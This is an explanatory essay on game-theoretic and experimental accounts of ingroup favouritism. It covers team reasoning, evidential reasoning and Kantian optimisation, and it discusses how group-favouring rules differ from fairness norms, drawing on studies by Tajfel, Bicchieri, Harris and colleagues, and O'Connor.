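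The 2012 model by Feng Fu and colleagues, reported in the Harvard Gazette, involves neither family nor territory. People in it can change groups, and they tend to join successful groups and copy successful habits. Since someone who copies a person's habits may also join that person's group, members tend to resemble one another, and a helper who helps fellow members mostly helps other helpers. The same reasoning doesn't apply to helping outsiders. If people changed groups constantly and at random, it would soon be impossible to infer anyone's habits from their group, and the model would become the same as Jansson's.

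### Outsiders who all look alike

Reputation can also make helping worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't automatically create a boundary between insiders and outsiders. Montrey and Shultz's *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) describes two attempts by Naoki Masuda to derive one. In the first, people knew each insider's reputation but only the average reputation of another group. Favouritism appeared only if people also judged insiders and outsiders by different rules. In the second, with Mitsuhiro Nakamura, people judged everyone by the same rules, and favouritism appeared if groups didn't share news with one another. Both models had to assume some boundary, the first in how people judge and the second in how far news travels.

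Montrey and Shultz simulated people who learn from their own experience, without reputation. Each of the 1,000 people has one of two arbitrary labels and plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same ten neighbours. A person who helps loses 1, and the neighbour gains 3. Each person estimates p, the chance that a neighbour helps if the person helps, and q, the chance that the neighbour helps if the person refuses. The person helps if 3p − 1 is greater than 3q, that is, if p exceeds q by more than one third. When people keep a separate record for every neighbour, they end up helping insiders and outsiders alike about 84 percent of the time.

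Montrey and Shultz then had people keep a single record for all members of the other group, to reproduce the well-known tendency to see outsiders as all alike. Help between groups collapsed, but help within groups survived.

Suppose that Ben has helped Ada all four times she helped him and refused all four times she refused him. By the model's rule for estimating chances, p is 5/6 and q is 1/6. If Ben then refuses to help her four times in a row, p falls to 1/2 and she stops helping him. Ben soon finds that refusing gets him no help either, and the two can start again. If Ada instead kept a single record for all outsiders, the four refusals might come from one neighbour, yet she would stop helping every outsider she knew. Those who had done nothing wrong would then count her refusals against her whole group.

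This favouritism benefits nobody. If people help 84 percent of the time, they get an average payoff of 1.68 per meeting. If half of their neighbours are outsiders and all help between the groups ends, the average falls to 0.84. Nobody in the model is selected for loyalty or wants outsiders to do badly, and each person responds sensibly to what they have recorded. The mistake is in the record, much as it was for the engineer in Weber's model who knew other departments only by their average.

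People helped members of other groups more when Montrey and Shultz raised the benefit of help relative to its cost, because a few refusals then mattered less. Increasing the number of groups also led to more help between them, since a person with ten neighbours from ten different groups is in effect keeping a record of each neighbour. With twenty groups, giving people fewer neighbours also increased this help, but with only two, people kept refusing outsiders even when they had just three neighbours.

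## When is it rational to ask "What should we do?"

In Imagawa and colleagues' stag hunt, people mostly chose the option that could pay more if they expected their partner to choose it too. But the partner was in the same position, so each choice depended on a guess about the other person's guess. The theory of team reasoning offers a way to avoid this circularity. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of actions for the group, and does their part in it.

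*What Is Team Reasoning?* opens with an example that the game theorist Michael Bacharach used to illustrate the problem. Two people each click on A or B without talking. Each gets £100 if both click on A, £1 if both click on B, and nothing if they click on different letters. Bacharach called games like this Hi-Lo.

Nearly everyone finds it obvious which option to choose. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 Dutch students chose the better option when it paid ten times as much as the other, and 54 also chose it when the payoffs were in the ratio 10 to 9.

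But a person who asks "What should I do?" can't reach this answer by reasoning alone. Ada should click on A if there is more than a 1 in 101 chance that Ben will, but Ben's choice depends on what he expects her to do. If each were sure that the other would click on B, B would be the best choice for both. Clicking on A together and clicking on B together are both Nash equilibria, and assuming that both players are rational and know it doesn't rule out either.

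Ada knows nothing about Ben, so she might treat his choice as a coin toss. Clicking on A would then be worth £50 to her on average, and clicking on B only 50p. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object that Ben can follow the same argument. He would then always click on A, which contradicts the assumption that he is equally likely to click on either.

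Loyalty doesn't help either. The players always get the same amount as each other, so a fully loyal Ada values the two outcomes at 200 and 2 instead of 100 and 1, and still doesn't know which to expect.

### The inference

Gold and Sugden write out team reasoning as an argument that each member can go through:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Each member thinks of the group as a single agent.
3. Each member wants the group to do as well as possible.
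4. One combination of actions is better for the group than any other.

Therefore, I should do my part in that combination.

The last three premises must be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In Bacharach's example, the best combination is for both to click on A, so Ada clicks on A. Her reasoning isn't circular because her conclusion doesn't depend on the condition "if Ben clicks on A". The argument gives no answer if two combinations tie for best, as they would if both letters paid £100. If the group has only one member, the argument is ordinary individual reasoning.

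The same argument applies to a prisoner's dilemma in which a helper who gets no help back loses more than in the version in the first section.

| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada helps** | 4, 4 | −2, 5 |
| **Ada refuses** | 5, −2 | 2, 2 |

Ada does better for herself by refusing, whatever Ben does. But if she and Ben reason as a team, they should both help, because together they get 8 if both help, 4 if both refuse and 3 if only one helps.

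Gold and Sugden point out that these seemingly contradictory conclusions rest on different premises about who is acting. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument for helping "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He says that if the numbers measure everything Ada wants, she will refuse. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, agrees to the extent that two people acting as a single agent are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. That seems right. Team reasoning shows what people should do if they think as a team. It leaves open whether they should think that way, and it doesn't show that individuals who care only about these payoffs should help.

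### When only some people think as a team

Ada may not know whether Ben sees the problem as theirs or as his own. Bacharach developed circumspect team reasoning for this case. Each player reasons as a team member with probability w, independently of the other, and otherwise reasons as an individual and refuses. Team reasoners know w and choose the rule for team reasoners that gives the pair the highest expected total.

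If the rule is to help, both players help with probability w², exactly one helps with probability 2w(1 − w), and neither helps with probability (1 − w)². The expected total is

8w² + 3 × 2w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)² = 4 − 2w + 6w²

If the rule is to refuse, the total is always 4. Helping is therefore better when 6w² is greater than 2w, or when w is above one third. A rule that only one of the two should help gives 4 − w, which is never better than refusing.

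| Probability w | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair's total if team reasoners help** | 3.84 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.33 | 8 |
| **Team reasoner's own payoff** | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Individual reasoner's own payoff** | 2.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | |

When w is between one third and two thirds, helping raises the pair's total, but a team reasoner gets less than the 2 she would get if everyone refused, so the individual reasoners gain more than the total increases.

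The threshold depends on the game. If one-sided help lowers the pair's total by L, and mutual help raises it by G, team reasoners should help when

w > 2L ÷ (2L + G)

Here L is 1 and G is 4. In a stag hunt that Aumann used, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. L is then 6 and G is 4, so team reasoners should hunt the stag only if w is above three quarters, assuming that individual reasoners play safe and hunt hares. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, where a helper gave up 1 so that the other gained 3, even one-sided help raised the total, so a team reasoner would help even if she were certain that the other player would refuse.

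Gold and Sugden report that between 40 and 50 percent of people typically cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money. Bacharach explains this by comparing the game to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Some players notice that both would gain by cooperating, while others notice that their partner could double-cross them. This explanation fits the figures, but that is weak evidence for it, because it doesn't predict how many players will see the game each way and so would fit any rate of cooperation.

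### Why a loyal person can still get stuck

Loyalty changes what Ada wants, whereas in team reasoning she thinks of the group as acting. The usual approach represents loyalty as an extra benefit to the loyal person and a greater tolerance of cost, as in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026). Bacharach used the term "team benefactor" for someone who wants the best for the group but still decides as an individual.

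In the game above, a fully loyal Ada compares the totals from helping and refusing. If she helps, the total is 8 if Ben helps and 3 if he refuses. If she refuses, it is 3 if Ben helps and 4 if he refuses. She should help if she thinks there is more than a one in six chance that Ben will. If both are fully loyal but each expects the other to refuse, both refuse, and neither can improve the total alone.

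The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a quarter of the population is fully loyal and in the habit of helping, while the rest always refuse. Each loyal person is right to go on helping, because one in four is above the one-in-six threshold. But a pair averages 3.875 with this habit and would average 4 if all the loyal people stopped helping. A team benefactor takes other people's habits as given, while team reasoners consider which habit they should all have.

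### Which group is the "we"?

The argument begins with "I am a member of this group", but Ada belongs to many groups. If the "we" is her guild, the best choice for the foreman's post is Ben. If the "we" is the whole town, the best choice is Clara. In the contest for the charter, a team of one guild fights as hard as a fully loyal guild, while a team of all eight people spends nothing. Team reasoning can therefore recommend favouritism or impartiality, depending on which group counts as "we", and it doesn't determine which group that is.

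Bacharach thought that whether people ask "What should we do?" depends on their psychology. In his view, people tend to see a group as "we" when its members have a common interest that they can't achieve separately. He called this condition strong interdependence, and a game has it if some combination of actions would be better for everyone than one of its Nash equilibria.

The charter contest has this property for all eight people, who would be better off if nobody petitioned. But the four members of one guild are in a similar position, since they would all gain by spending more together if the other guild's spending stayed the same. Bacharach's condition therefore doesn't determine which "we" will come to mind. His remark about double-crossing may help explain it. If all eight agreed to spend nothing, any one of them could raise their own payoff from 50 to almost 100 with a token effort.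 Ben gains only 11 by idling in a loyal guild that faces a selfish one. It is probably easier to think of people as partners when they have less to gain by cheating.

Sugden treats joining a team as a choice, on the conditions that everyone benefits and that each person has reason to believe the others will do their part. In his later work, he measures benefit against the most that a person can guarantee themselves whatever the others do, which is 2 in the prisoner's dilemma above. A team reasoner who helps therefore expects to get more than 2 only if w is above two thirds. Gold and Colman suggest that Sugden's demand for assurance amounts to requiring that w be 1.

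Gold and Sugden compare this kind of reasoning to a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it only once enough have done so. People can get the assurance that others will do their part from a public announcement or from long experience, such as living where strangers usually give directions when asked. Ada has probably seen her guildmates do their part many times, but has rarely or never seen members of the rival guild do so. So on Sugden's account, she could be ready to cooperate with anyone and still end up cooperating mostly with insiders. This resembles Yamagishi's group heuristic, except that it doesn't involve a fear of exclusion.

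However, Sugden's later version loses some of the theory's original appeal because it no longer singles out A. Clicking on B together also benefits both players, since £1 is more than the £0 they can guarantee themselves.

Other philosophers have proposed that morality or reason should settle the boundary. Donald Regan argued in 1980 that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences for everyone. If only one guild followed this rule, it would spend nothing on the charter and let the other guild have it. Susan Hurley argued that people should ask which possible group ought to act, and judge this by goals that don't belong to any particular person or group.

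Gold and Colman doubt that rationality in the usual sense, choosing the best means to one's goals, can answer Hurley's question. To rank the possible teams, Ada needs a goal, and that goal has to be somebody's. Being the one who decides is not enough to make her own goals the standard. Strictly, the one who decides is Ada at this moment, and few people think that her wishes tonight should override her interests over the rest of her life. Gold and Colman conclude that an argument for identifying with a particular group would have to come from morality.

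### Does the argument smuggle in a commitment?

Suppose Ada has concluded that she and Ben should both help. Before acting, she asks what would be best for her. If Ben helps, she gets 5 by refusing and 4 by helping. An opponent of team reasoning can say that only a commitment stops her from refusing, and that the premise about thinking of the group as a single agent hides this commitment. The objection matters in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Hi-Lo, where nobody gains by abandoning their part.

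Bacharach answers that Ada isn't holding herself to anything, because while she sees the problem as "ours", she doesn't ask what is best for her alone. But Petersson notes that the theory can describe what happens in such games only if players can switch between the two views. If Ada can switch before she acts, seeing the problem as "ours" doesn't guarantee that she helps.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people form a "plural subject" by expressing their commitment to one another, and that each is then obliged to act on it. Gold and Sugden observe that Ada's reason for helping is then that she should keep her commitments, rather than that helping is the best way to achieve the group's goal. Sugden's account also includes a commitment, but it takes effect only when others have made it too.

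It wouldn't be enough that Ada and Ben would have agreed to help if they had talked. Gold and Colman quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Even a real promise may give people who reason as individuals little reason to trust each other. In Aumann's stag hunt, Ben wants Ada to hunt the stag even if he plans to hunt hares, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. He would therefore promise to hunt the stag whatever he planned to do, so Ada can't infer his plans from his promise. So in the prisoner's dilemma, I-reasoners need a penalty for breaking their word, while we-reasoners need some reason not to go back to thinking as individuals.

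### "What if everyone did that?"

The economist John Roemer's theory of Kantian optimisation also recommends helping in the prisoner's dilemma. A Kantian optimiser chooses the action that would be best if everyone took it. Both helping gives 4 and both refusing gives 2, so she helps. Unlike a circumspect team reasoner, she ignores how likely the other player is to help, so she would help even if w were 0.1.

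She also considers only cases in which everyone does the same thing, while a team can give its members different tasks. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) gives the example of a prize that a player wins only by being the sole person to submit their name. With 20 players, the best common rule is for each to submit with a probability of one in twenty, and somebody then wins about 38 percent of the time. A team that could agree on one member to submit would win every time, but it needs a way to pick that member, such as choosing the eldest. Otherwise twenty combinations are equally good, and the argument for team reasoning doesn't determine which one to choose.

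The philosopher Jon Elster objects that Kantian optimisers act as though they could influence choices outside their control, which he calls magical thinking. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, whether or not they should. Kantian optimisation, like team reasoning, doesn't determine who belongs to the group. In the charter contest, asking "What if everyone did that?" leads to full effort if "everyone" means the guild and to no effort if it means all eight people.

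### One's own choice as evidence

Ada might also help because she takes her own choice as evidence about Ben's. In 1984 George Quattrone and Amos Tversky described a "voter's illusion", in which people are more willing to vote if they believe that turnout among their party's supporters will decide the election. A single vote hardly matters, but a person who votes can take their own vote as a sign that like-minded people are voting too.

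Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, argues that this kind of evidential reasoning explains cooperation without team reasoning or loyalty. His account starts from social projection, people's tendency to expect others to act as they do. Suppose Ada thinks there is a probability q that Ben will make the same choice as she does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, she expects a payoff of 6q − 2 if she helps and 5 − 3q if she refuses, so she helps if q is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. In Hi-Lo, she clicks on A whenever q is above zero.

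Krueger reports that most people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but have little idea what outsiders will do. This difference could produce favouritism by itself. If Ada thinks that a guildmate will match her choice 80 percent of the time and an outsider 50 percent of the time, she helps the guildmate and refuses the outsider, even if she cares only about her own payoff.

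According to Gold and Colman, most decision theorists consider such reasoning irrational, because Ada's choice doesn't cause Ben's. If she refuses, that may be a sign that he will too, but she gets more by refusing, whatever he does. Krueger replies that people need only believe that their own choice is evidence of what others will do, not that they can make others cooperate.

He also argues that Bacharach's w turns team reasoning into evidential reasoning, since both depend on predicting what others will do. But w doesn't change with Ada's choice, and whatever its value, she gets more for herself by refusing. When a circumspect team reasoner helps, it is because the pair gains, whereas an evidential reasoner helps because she expects to gain herself.

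Krueger also complains that team reasoning revives the idea of a group mind, in which groups have thoughts of their own. Gold and Colman's version doesn't need a group mind, since each person does their own reasoning and the "we" is part of how they see the problem. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not it has a mind. A fully loyal guild would pass that test in the charter contest, because it would spend as much as one person fighting for the whole prize.

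### Experiments on team reasoning

These theories are difficult to test against one another because they often predict the same choices. In an experiment by Colman, Pulford and Rose, most people chose the option with the highest joint payoff instead of the one that led to a Nash equilibrium. Krueger objected that people would make the same choices if they expected others to choose as they did.

*Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2023) uses a game that separates team reasoning from another rival, level-k reasoning, in which people assume that others think one step less than they do. Two players see the same four cards, worth 10, 10, 10 and 9 points, and score only if they pick the same card. They can't coordinate on a particular ten, because the patterns that distinguish the cards are hidden on the back and each player sees the cards in a different order. In the simplest version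 of level-k reasoning, the least sophisticated players pick at random, so everyone else picks a ten. But two players who both pick a ten match only a third of the time, so each scores 3.3 points on average. If both pick the nine, each gets 9, so a team should pick the nine.

The first experiment recruited 632 students online. To make some of them think as "we", the researchers paired them with people of the same nationality and political preference, had them read a passage full of words such as "we" and "our", and let one roll of a die decide whether both partners' winnings tripled. None of this made them feel closer to their partner or choose more like a team. People who felt closer to their partner made slightly more team choices, but the correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3 percent of the variation. Because the researchers measured closeness after the games, the choices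 may have affected how close people felt.

The treatment made partners seem more similar, which is useful for judging social projection. An evidential reasoner should also pick the nine, and more readily with a similar partner. But the greater similarity didn't change people's choices.

In the second experiment, 220 people played either with a friend they brought or with a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, but they made about as many team choices and earned no more. Closeness predicted team choices only among strangers, with a correlation of 0.25. Among friends, each person's belief about how their friend would approach the game predicted their choices. When the researchers sorted players by their pattern of choices, 46 percent of strangers looked like team reasoners, compared with 21 percent of friends. They decided on this sorting only after seeing the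 other results, so the difference needs to be tested on new data. It suggests that people who know each other well may try to predict each other instead of asking what "we" should do. If so, team reasoning may matter less in a long-standing guild than among strangers with something in common.

Changing the task seems to work better than trying to make people feel like a group. In *Team reasoning*, Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or to pass and let the pot grow. Players cooperated more when the game had an obvious joint goal, such as two footballers trying to score, and results were similar in a beer garden during the 2014 World Cup. The joint goal may have led players to think as a team. But it may also have made each player more confident that the other would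 pass, which is enough to make a selfish player pass.

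## How does a group-favouring rule differ from a fairness norm?

Clara could complain that the best builder should have been made foreman. Ada could answer that she was following a rule too, one that her guildmates also follow. A fairness norm is a shared rule that treats people in the same position the same way, and that people back with expectations and disapproval. We can test whether Ada's rule is a fairness norm by swapping the candidates' guild membership, looking at cases where following the rule doesn't benefit the person following it, and asking what people expect of one another.

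### Swapping the guild cards

A rule is impartial if its verdict stays the same when the people or groups involved swap places. Suppose Clara is a better builder than Ben, but only he belongs to the guild. If they swap membership status and keep their skills, "appoint the best builder" still gives Clara the post. "Appoint a fellow member" gives it to Ben before the swap and to Clara after, so that rule isn't impartial.

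Ada might reply that she claims no privilege for her own guild. She thinks everyone should favour their own group, and she wouldn't blame a member of the rival guild for turning her down. This case is harder because her rule names no group and would stay the same if the two guilds traded names. But Clara's complaint is about Ada's choice between her and Ben, and Ada would still reverse that choice if Clara and Ben swapped cards. So a rule can apply equally to everyone and still be partial. Philosophers call a rule like Ada's agent-relative, because what it requires depends on who is choosing.

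The difference affects how resources are distributed. Suppose the town has 100 posts and two guilds of 50 members each, and Ada's guild controls 80 of the posts while the rival guild controls 20. If everyone favours their own guild, Ada's guildmates average 1.6 posts each and members of the rival guild average 0.4. If each guild controlled 50 posts, the averages would be equal, but Clara, who belongs to neither guild, would still get nothing.

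Swapping only the cards can also make a group-favouring rule look fair. "Appoint someone who trained in our workshop" doesn't mention the guild, and Clara would lose under it even with Ben's card. But if only guild members may train there, the rule favours the guild just as the old one did. So the swap has to include everything that comes with membership and has no bearing on the job. People will disagree about what is irrelevant to the job, since the workshop may train better foremen.

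### When the rule doesn't pay

The guild has a reason to keep the rule "appoint a fellow member" as long as its members benefit from it overall, but would lose that reason if they found that open appointments won them more contracts. Clara's claim to equal treatment doesn't depend on anyone benefiting from it. One way to tell the two kinds of rule apart is to ask which excuses people accept. "It wouldn't have helped us this time" is a reasonable excuse for dropping a heuristic, but a poor one for treating somebody unfairly.

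Behaviour alone often can't show whether someone is following a fairness norm. A person who turns down $20 in the ultimatum game may be standing up for fairness, or may be applying a habit that is useful in other situations.

A group-favouring rule is hardest to tell apart from a fairness norm when a group is strictly fair to its own members because this helps it compete. Suppose the members of Ada's guild stay fully loyal only as long as the guild shares out its work and posts evenly, and one open case of favouritism among members would make them all selfish. If that happened, each member would expect 43.75 instead of 64 in the contest for the charter against a selfish rival. The guild therefore has a strong reason to be scrupulous in choosing between Ben and Dora. Swapping their names would not change its decision, and members would condemn anyone who cheated either of them. Inside the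 guild, its rule would look exactly like a fairness norm. But the prospect of losing 20.25 each gives members no reason to treat Clara fairly, because she is not a member. If she applied, the guild's rule would no longer match a fairness norm.

The two could also differ inside the guild, though only in rarer cases. For example, an old member might no longer be able to help with petitions, and nobody would hear how the guild treated her. If the guild still gives her an equal share, its fairness isn't just a way of winning against other groups.

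Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2010), in *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, found both patterns among 525 Swiss Army officers randomly assigned to platoons. When the platoons weren't competing, officers cooperated more with their own platoon in a prisoner's dilemma and paid to punish people who defected. This punishment looks like norm enforcement. When the platoons competed, cooperation within them rose further, but officers now punished outsiders whether or not they had cooperated, which can't uphold a norm of cooperation.

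### What people expect of one another

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know and prefer to follow if they hold two expectations. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't.

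These conditions separate norms from conventions such as driving on the left, where it is enough to know what others do, and from personal convictions, which people keep whatever others do or think. Ada is following a norm if she appoints guild members because her guildmates do and would think badly of her if she didn't, but not if she does it because she is fond of them or because it usually works out well for her.

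Favouritism can therefore be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, just as fairness can. Her conditions distinguish norms from private habits, but we still need the swap to distinguish fair norms from partial ones.

| Rule | Same verdict after the swap? | Do people hold to it when it doesn't pay? | Do shared expectations support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appoint the best builder, in a town that condemns anything else** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
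| **Appoint a member, as Ada's private habit** | No | Only by mistake | No |
| **Appoint a member, in a guild that shames those who don't** | No | Often | Yes, inside the guild |
| **Treat members equally, to keep them loyal** | Inside the guild only | No | Yes, inside the guild |

The two kinds of expectation can also conflict. In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told people who were about to divide money what others had done, what others thought one should do, or both. When the two messages conflicted, what others had done influenced their choices more. So people who think favouritism is wrong may still practise it in a town where everyone expects others to do so.

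### Do people treat favouritism as a norm?

Tajfel thought that the schoolboys in his experiments compromised between two norms, which he called "groupness" and "fairness" in Scientific American's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970). Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes the first study, in which 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a school in Bristol were told they had been grouped by how well they had estimated numbers of dots.

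The second study let the boys choose among 13 pairs of amounts. In one set, the pairs ran from 7 points for the insider and 1 for the outsider, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. Each step gave the insider one more point and the outsider two more. A boy who chose 8 and 3, the example in Lumen Learning, gave the insider 5 points fewer than the equal split in order to give the outsider 10 fewer.

Loyalty and spite alone don't easily explain a choice like that. If a boy has fixed weights a and s, each step up the row changes his utility by a − 2s, so he should go to the top of the row if a is greater than 2s and to the bottom if it is smaller. A boy who stops in between may also be weighing something else, plausibly a wish not to be too unfair.

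Tajfel's explanation has a weakness. He inferred the norm from the choices it was meant to explain, so he could have attributed an equal split to fairness and a lopsided one to groupness. Better evidence would come from measuring what people expect, or what they disapprove of, separately from what they choose.

For *Is it a Norm to Favour Your Own Group?*, Harris, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) recruited 359 people in Cambridge and Nottingham, mostly students, and randomly assigned them to groups of four, each paired with a group of three. Each member of the larger group chose how to pay the other three members and the three outsiders, and a die roll then determined whose choice counted. At one extreme, each insider received 4,500 tokens and each outsider lost 1,500. At the other extreme, these amounts were reversed, and an option in between gave all six people 1,500. The decider received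 4,500 tokens (about £3) whatever they chose.

In some sessions, other people could then pay to reduce the decider's earnings. Each of these sessions had only one kind of punisher: the decider's own groupmates, the outsiders, or a bystander who belonged to neither group.

| Who could punish | Choices favouring the decider's group | Equal splits | Punishers who paid to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 81% | 19% | |
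| **Groupmates** | 85% | 13% | 3 of 36 |
| **Outsiders** | 52% | 38% | 14 of 36 |
| **A bystander** | 84% | 16% | 1 of 16 |

Groupmates hardly ever objected to favouritism, and the only three who punished anyone each punished someone who had chosen less than the maximum for the group. Harris and colleagues take this to mean that insiders regard favouritism as the norm, although three people are weak evidence.

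Outsiders objected more often, but not because favouritism surprised them. Across all sessions, 90 percent of outsiders predicted that the decider would favour the decider's own group. Of the 14 outsiders who punished, 57 percent had predicted even more favouritism than the decider showed. In Bicchieri's terms, people on both sides had the same empirical expectations, but only some of the outsiders thought the decider ought to have behaved differently.

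Five of the 14 outsiders punished a decider who had split the money equally. They may have wanted more for themselves or been annoyed by a show of virtue, but they weren't enforcing an impartial rule of fairness.

The bystanders matter most here, because they had nothing to gain from either outcome. Only one of the 16 punished anyone, and most said they saw no need to pay for it, which is weaker than approval. Punishment also cost them more, since 100 tokens removed only 300 from the decider's earnings, compared with 500 when a group member paid. Still, if hardly any neutral person will pay to stop favouritism, only its victims are left to restrain it.

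Saying they support equality between groups doesn't seem to stop people from favouring their own. Although 84 percent of participants agreed that we should do what we can to equalise conditions for different groups, 76 percent of all choices favoured the chooser's own group.

### Whose victims do bystanders protect?

Bystanders may care more when the victim belongs to their own group. Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr tested this in Papua New Guinea with members of two clans that were not hostile to each other. *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog post about their study, describes the game. One player, the dictator, received 10 kina, about a good day's wages, and decided how much to give to a second player. A third player, the bystander, had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 to punish the dictator, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. The players knew one another's clans but not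 one another's identities.

Bystanders punished stingy dictators whatever clans were involved, and punished stingier transfers more, so the norm of sharing applied across clans. But they punished most when only the dictator was an outsider, somewhat less when all three players belonged to one clan, and much less when the recipient was an outsider. Changing only the recipient's clan, with the same dictator and transfer, changes the punishment. So bystanders favoured their own clan when enforcing the norm, even though the norm itself might treat the clans alike.

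The dictators anticipated this. They gave more to their own clan, and they were less likely to split the money equally when the bystander was a fellow clan member, from whom they expected leniency. Bernhard and colleagues also estimated how much dictators would have given if they expected no punishment. This voluntary part was 57 percent of the average transfer when dictator and recipient belonged to the same clan, and 20 percent when they didn't. Dictators seem to have felt some obligation to outsiders, but to have needed the threat of punishment much more than when giving to their own clan.

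The bystanders may not have been enforcing a norm at all. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) argue that people punish on behalf of others because of a psychology of deterrence that protects their own interests. According to *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, a bystander who sees an outsider mistreat an insider is likely to infer that they could be next. A bystander has much less reason to worry when a dictator from their own clan mistreats an outsider. This explanation fits the two extremes in Papua New Guinea well. It also makes punishment a heuristic that benefits the punisher rather than a rule that binds whether or not it does. But the players were anonymous, so punishers couldn't have built a reputation for toughness in the game itself, and the explanation again relies on a habit that works elsewhere.

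Punishment doesn't always follow group lines. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, players could keep their points, put them into a fund for their own small group or put them into one that benefited all the groups. Over 20 rounds, they punished insiders and outsiders at comparable levels, perhaps because the shared fund gave them a stake in everyone's contributions. Even with similar totals, though, players could have been stricter with one side for the same behaviour.

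### Breaking a rule that nobody can check

In all of these games, the victims, the bystanders or the other players could respond to what someone did. *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy* removed that possibility. Its 376 participants each played alone at home, connected online. In each of 30 rounds, they mentally chose one of two cups, one for a member of their own group and the other for an outsider. They then rolled a die and were supposed to put a coin in the chosen cup if it showed 1, 2 or 3, and in the other cup otherwise. Nobody else could see the die or know which cup they had chosen, but over the 30 rounds an honest player would put about 15 coins in each.

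In the sessions that used two cups throughout, insiders got 3.8 percent more than an honest player would have given them in the first 30 rounds, which could be chance, and 7.8 percent more, or about one extra coin, in the next 30. In another set of sessions, insiders got 11.2 percent more in the first half. A third cup was then added for someone from the same university who liked the same painter but had attended a different session. An honest player would put 10 coins in each of the three cups. On average, insiders got 11.8, people in this third category 9.7 and outsiders 8.5. People who shared only the university, or only the taste in paintings, got about as little as complete outsiders.

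These results suggest that neither kind of rule depends entirely on being watched. Participants followed an impartial rule for most of their coins, although nobody could have caught them breaking it. They also bent the rule for insiders, who could not have reproached them for following it. Bicchieri's account allows for this, since some people want to meet expectations they consider legitimate even when no one will check. But participants were paid partly from coins that an insider had allocated, so they may also have favoured insiders in the hope of a return, as Tajfel's boys may have.

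### Unequal conventions without ill will

The unequal treatment discussed so far comes from loyalty, fear or the expectation of favours. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) that it can arise without any of these, because visible differences help people coordinate. In many situations, two people do best by doing different things. When two people dance, for example, one has to lead and the other follow.

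Suppose two carts meet in a narrow lane. If one driver goes first and the other gives way, the first gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both push ahead or both wait, they get nothing. If drivers can't tell each other apart, the stable outcome is that they push ahead three-quarters of the time and average 0.75 per meeting. Now suppose drivers can see guild badges and fall into a habit where non-members give way to members. Whenever a member meets a non-member, the member gets 3 and the non-member gets 1.

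Clara doesn't gain by refusing to give way, because she would get 0 instead of 1. She also does better than she would if nobody wore badges. This is why such conventions can last. The badge settles who gives way, and even those who get less than others under the convention would rather keep it than have none. Members needn't like one another or dislike Clara. The opposite convention, in which members give way, would be just as stable. If drivers took turns, everyone would average 2. The badge doesn't help when two members meet, so they still average 0.75.

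O'Connor applies the same reasoning to dividing things. Suppose a member and a non-member have 10 to divide, and each asks for 4, 5 or 6. Each gets what they ask for if the requests total 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Splitting equally is stable, but so is a habit in which members ask for 6 and non-members for 4. If more than a fifth of members ask for 6 and the rest ask for 5, a non-member does best by asking for 4, which is guaranteed. If more than five-sixths of non-members ask for 4 and the rest ask for 5, a member does best by asking for 6. Each side is then only adapting to the other, and a chance difference in early habits can become permanent.

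In models by O'Connor and Justin Bruner, small groups are often at a disadvantage in this process. Members of a small minority meet majority members constantly but are rarely met by any given majority member, so the minority adapts sooner. While habits are unsettled, the safe way to adapt is to ask for less. Under other assumptions, the group that learns faster comes out ahead.

In *Natural Justice* (2005), the game theorist Ken Binmore also starts from the fact that people who deal with one another repeatedly could settle into many different stable arrangements and need some way of choosing one. He argues that fairness norms evolved as a way of choosing. People who disagree imagine not knowing which position will be theirs, and ask what they would accept. In the lane, they could imagine tossing a coin to decide whose group always goes first. But if nobody can enforce the result, whoever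 loses will demand another toss, so only an arrangement that treats both positions equally, such as taking turns, will hold.

O'Connor and Binmore therefore agree that both fair and unfair conventions can last because nobody gains by abandoning them alone. This undermines part of the contrast between fairness norms, which are supposed to bind people even when following them brings no benefit, and heuristics, which are supposed to benefit the people who use them. On Binmore's view, people usually do benefit from following a fairness norm, as long as others follow it too. The two kinds of convention still differ in how people choose between the positions, which they do by looking at a badge under the unfair convention and by imagining exchanging places under the fair one.

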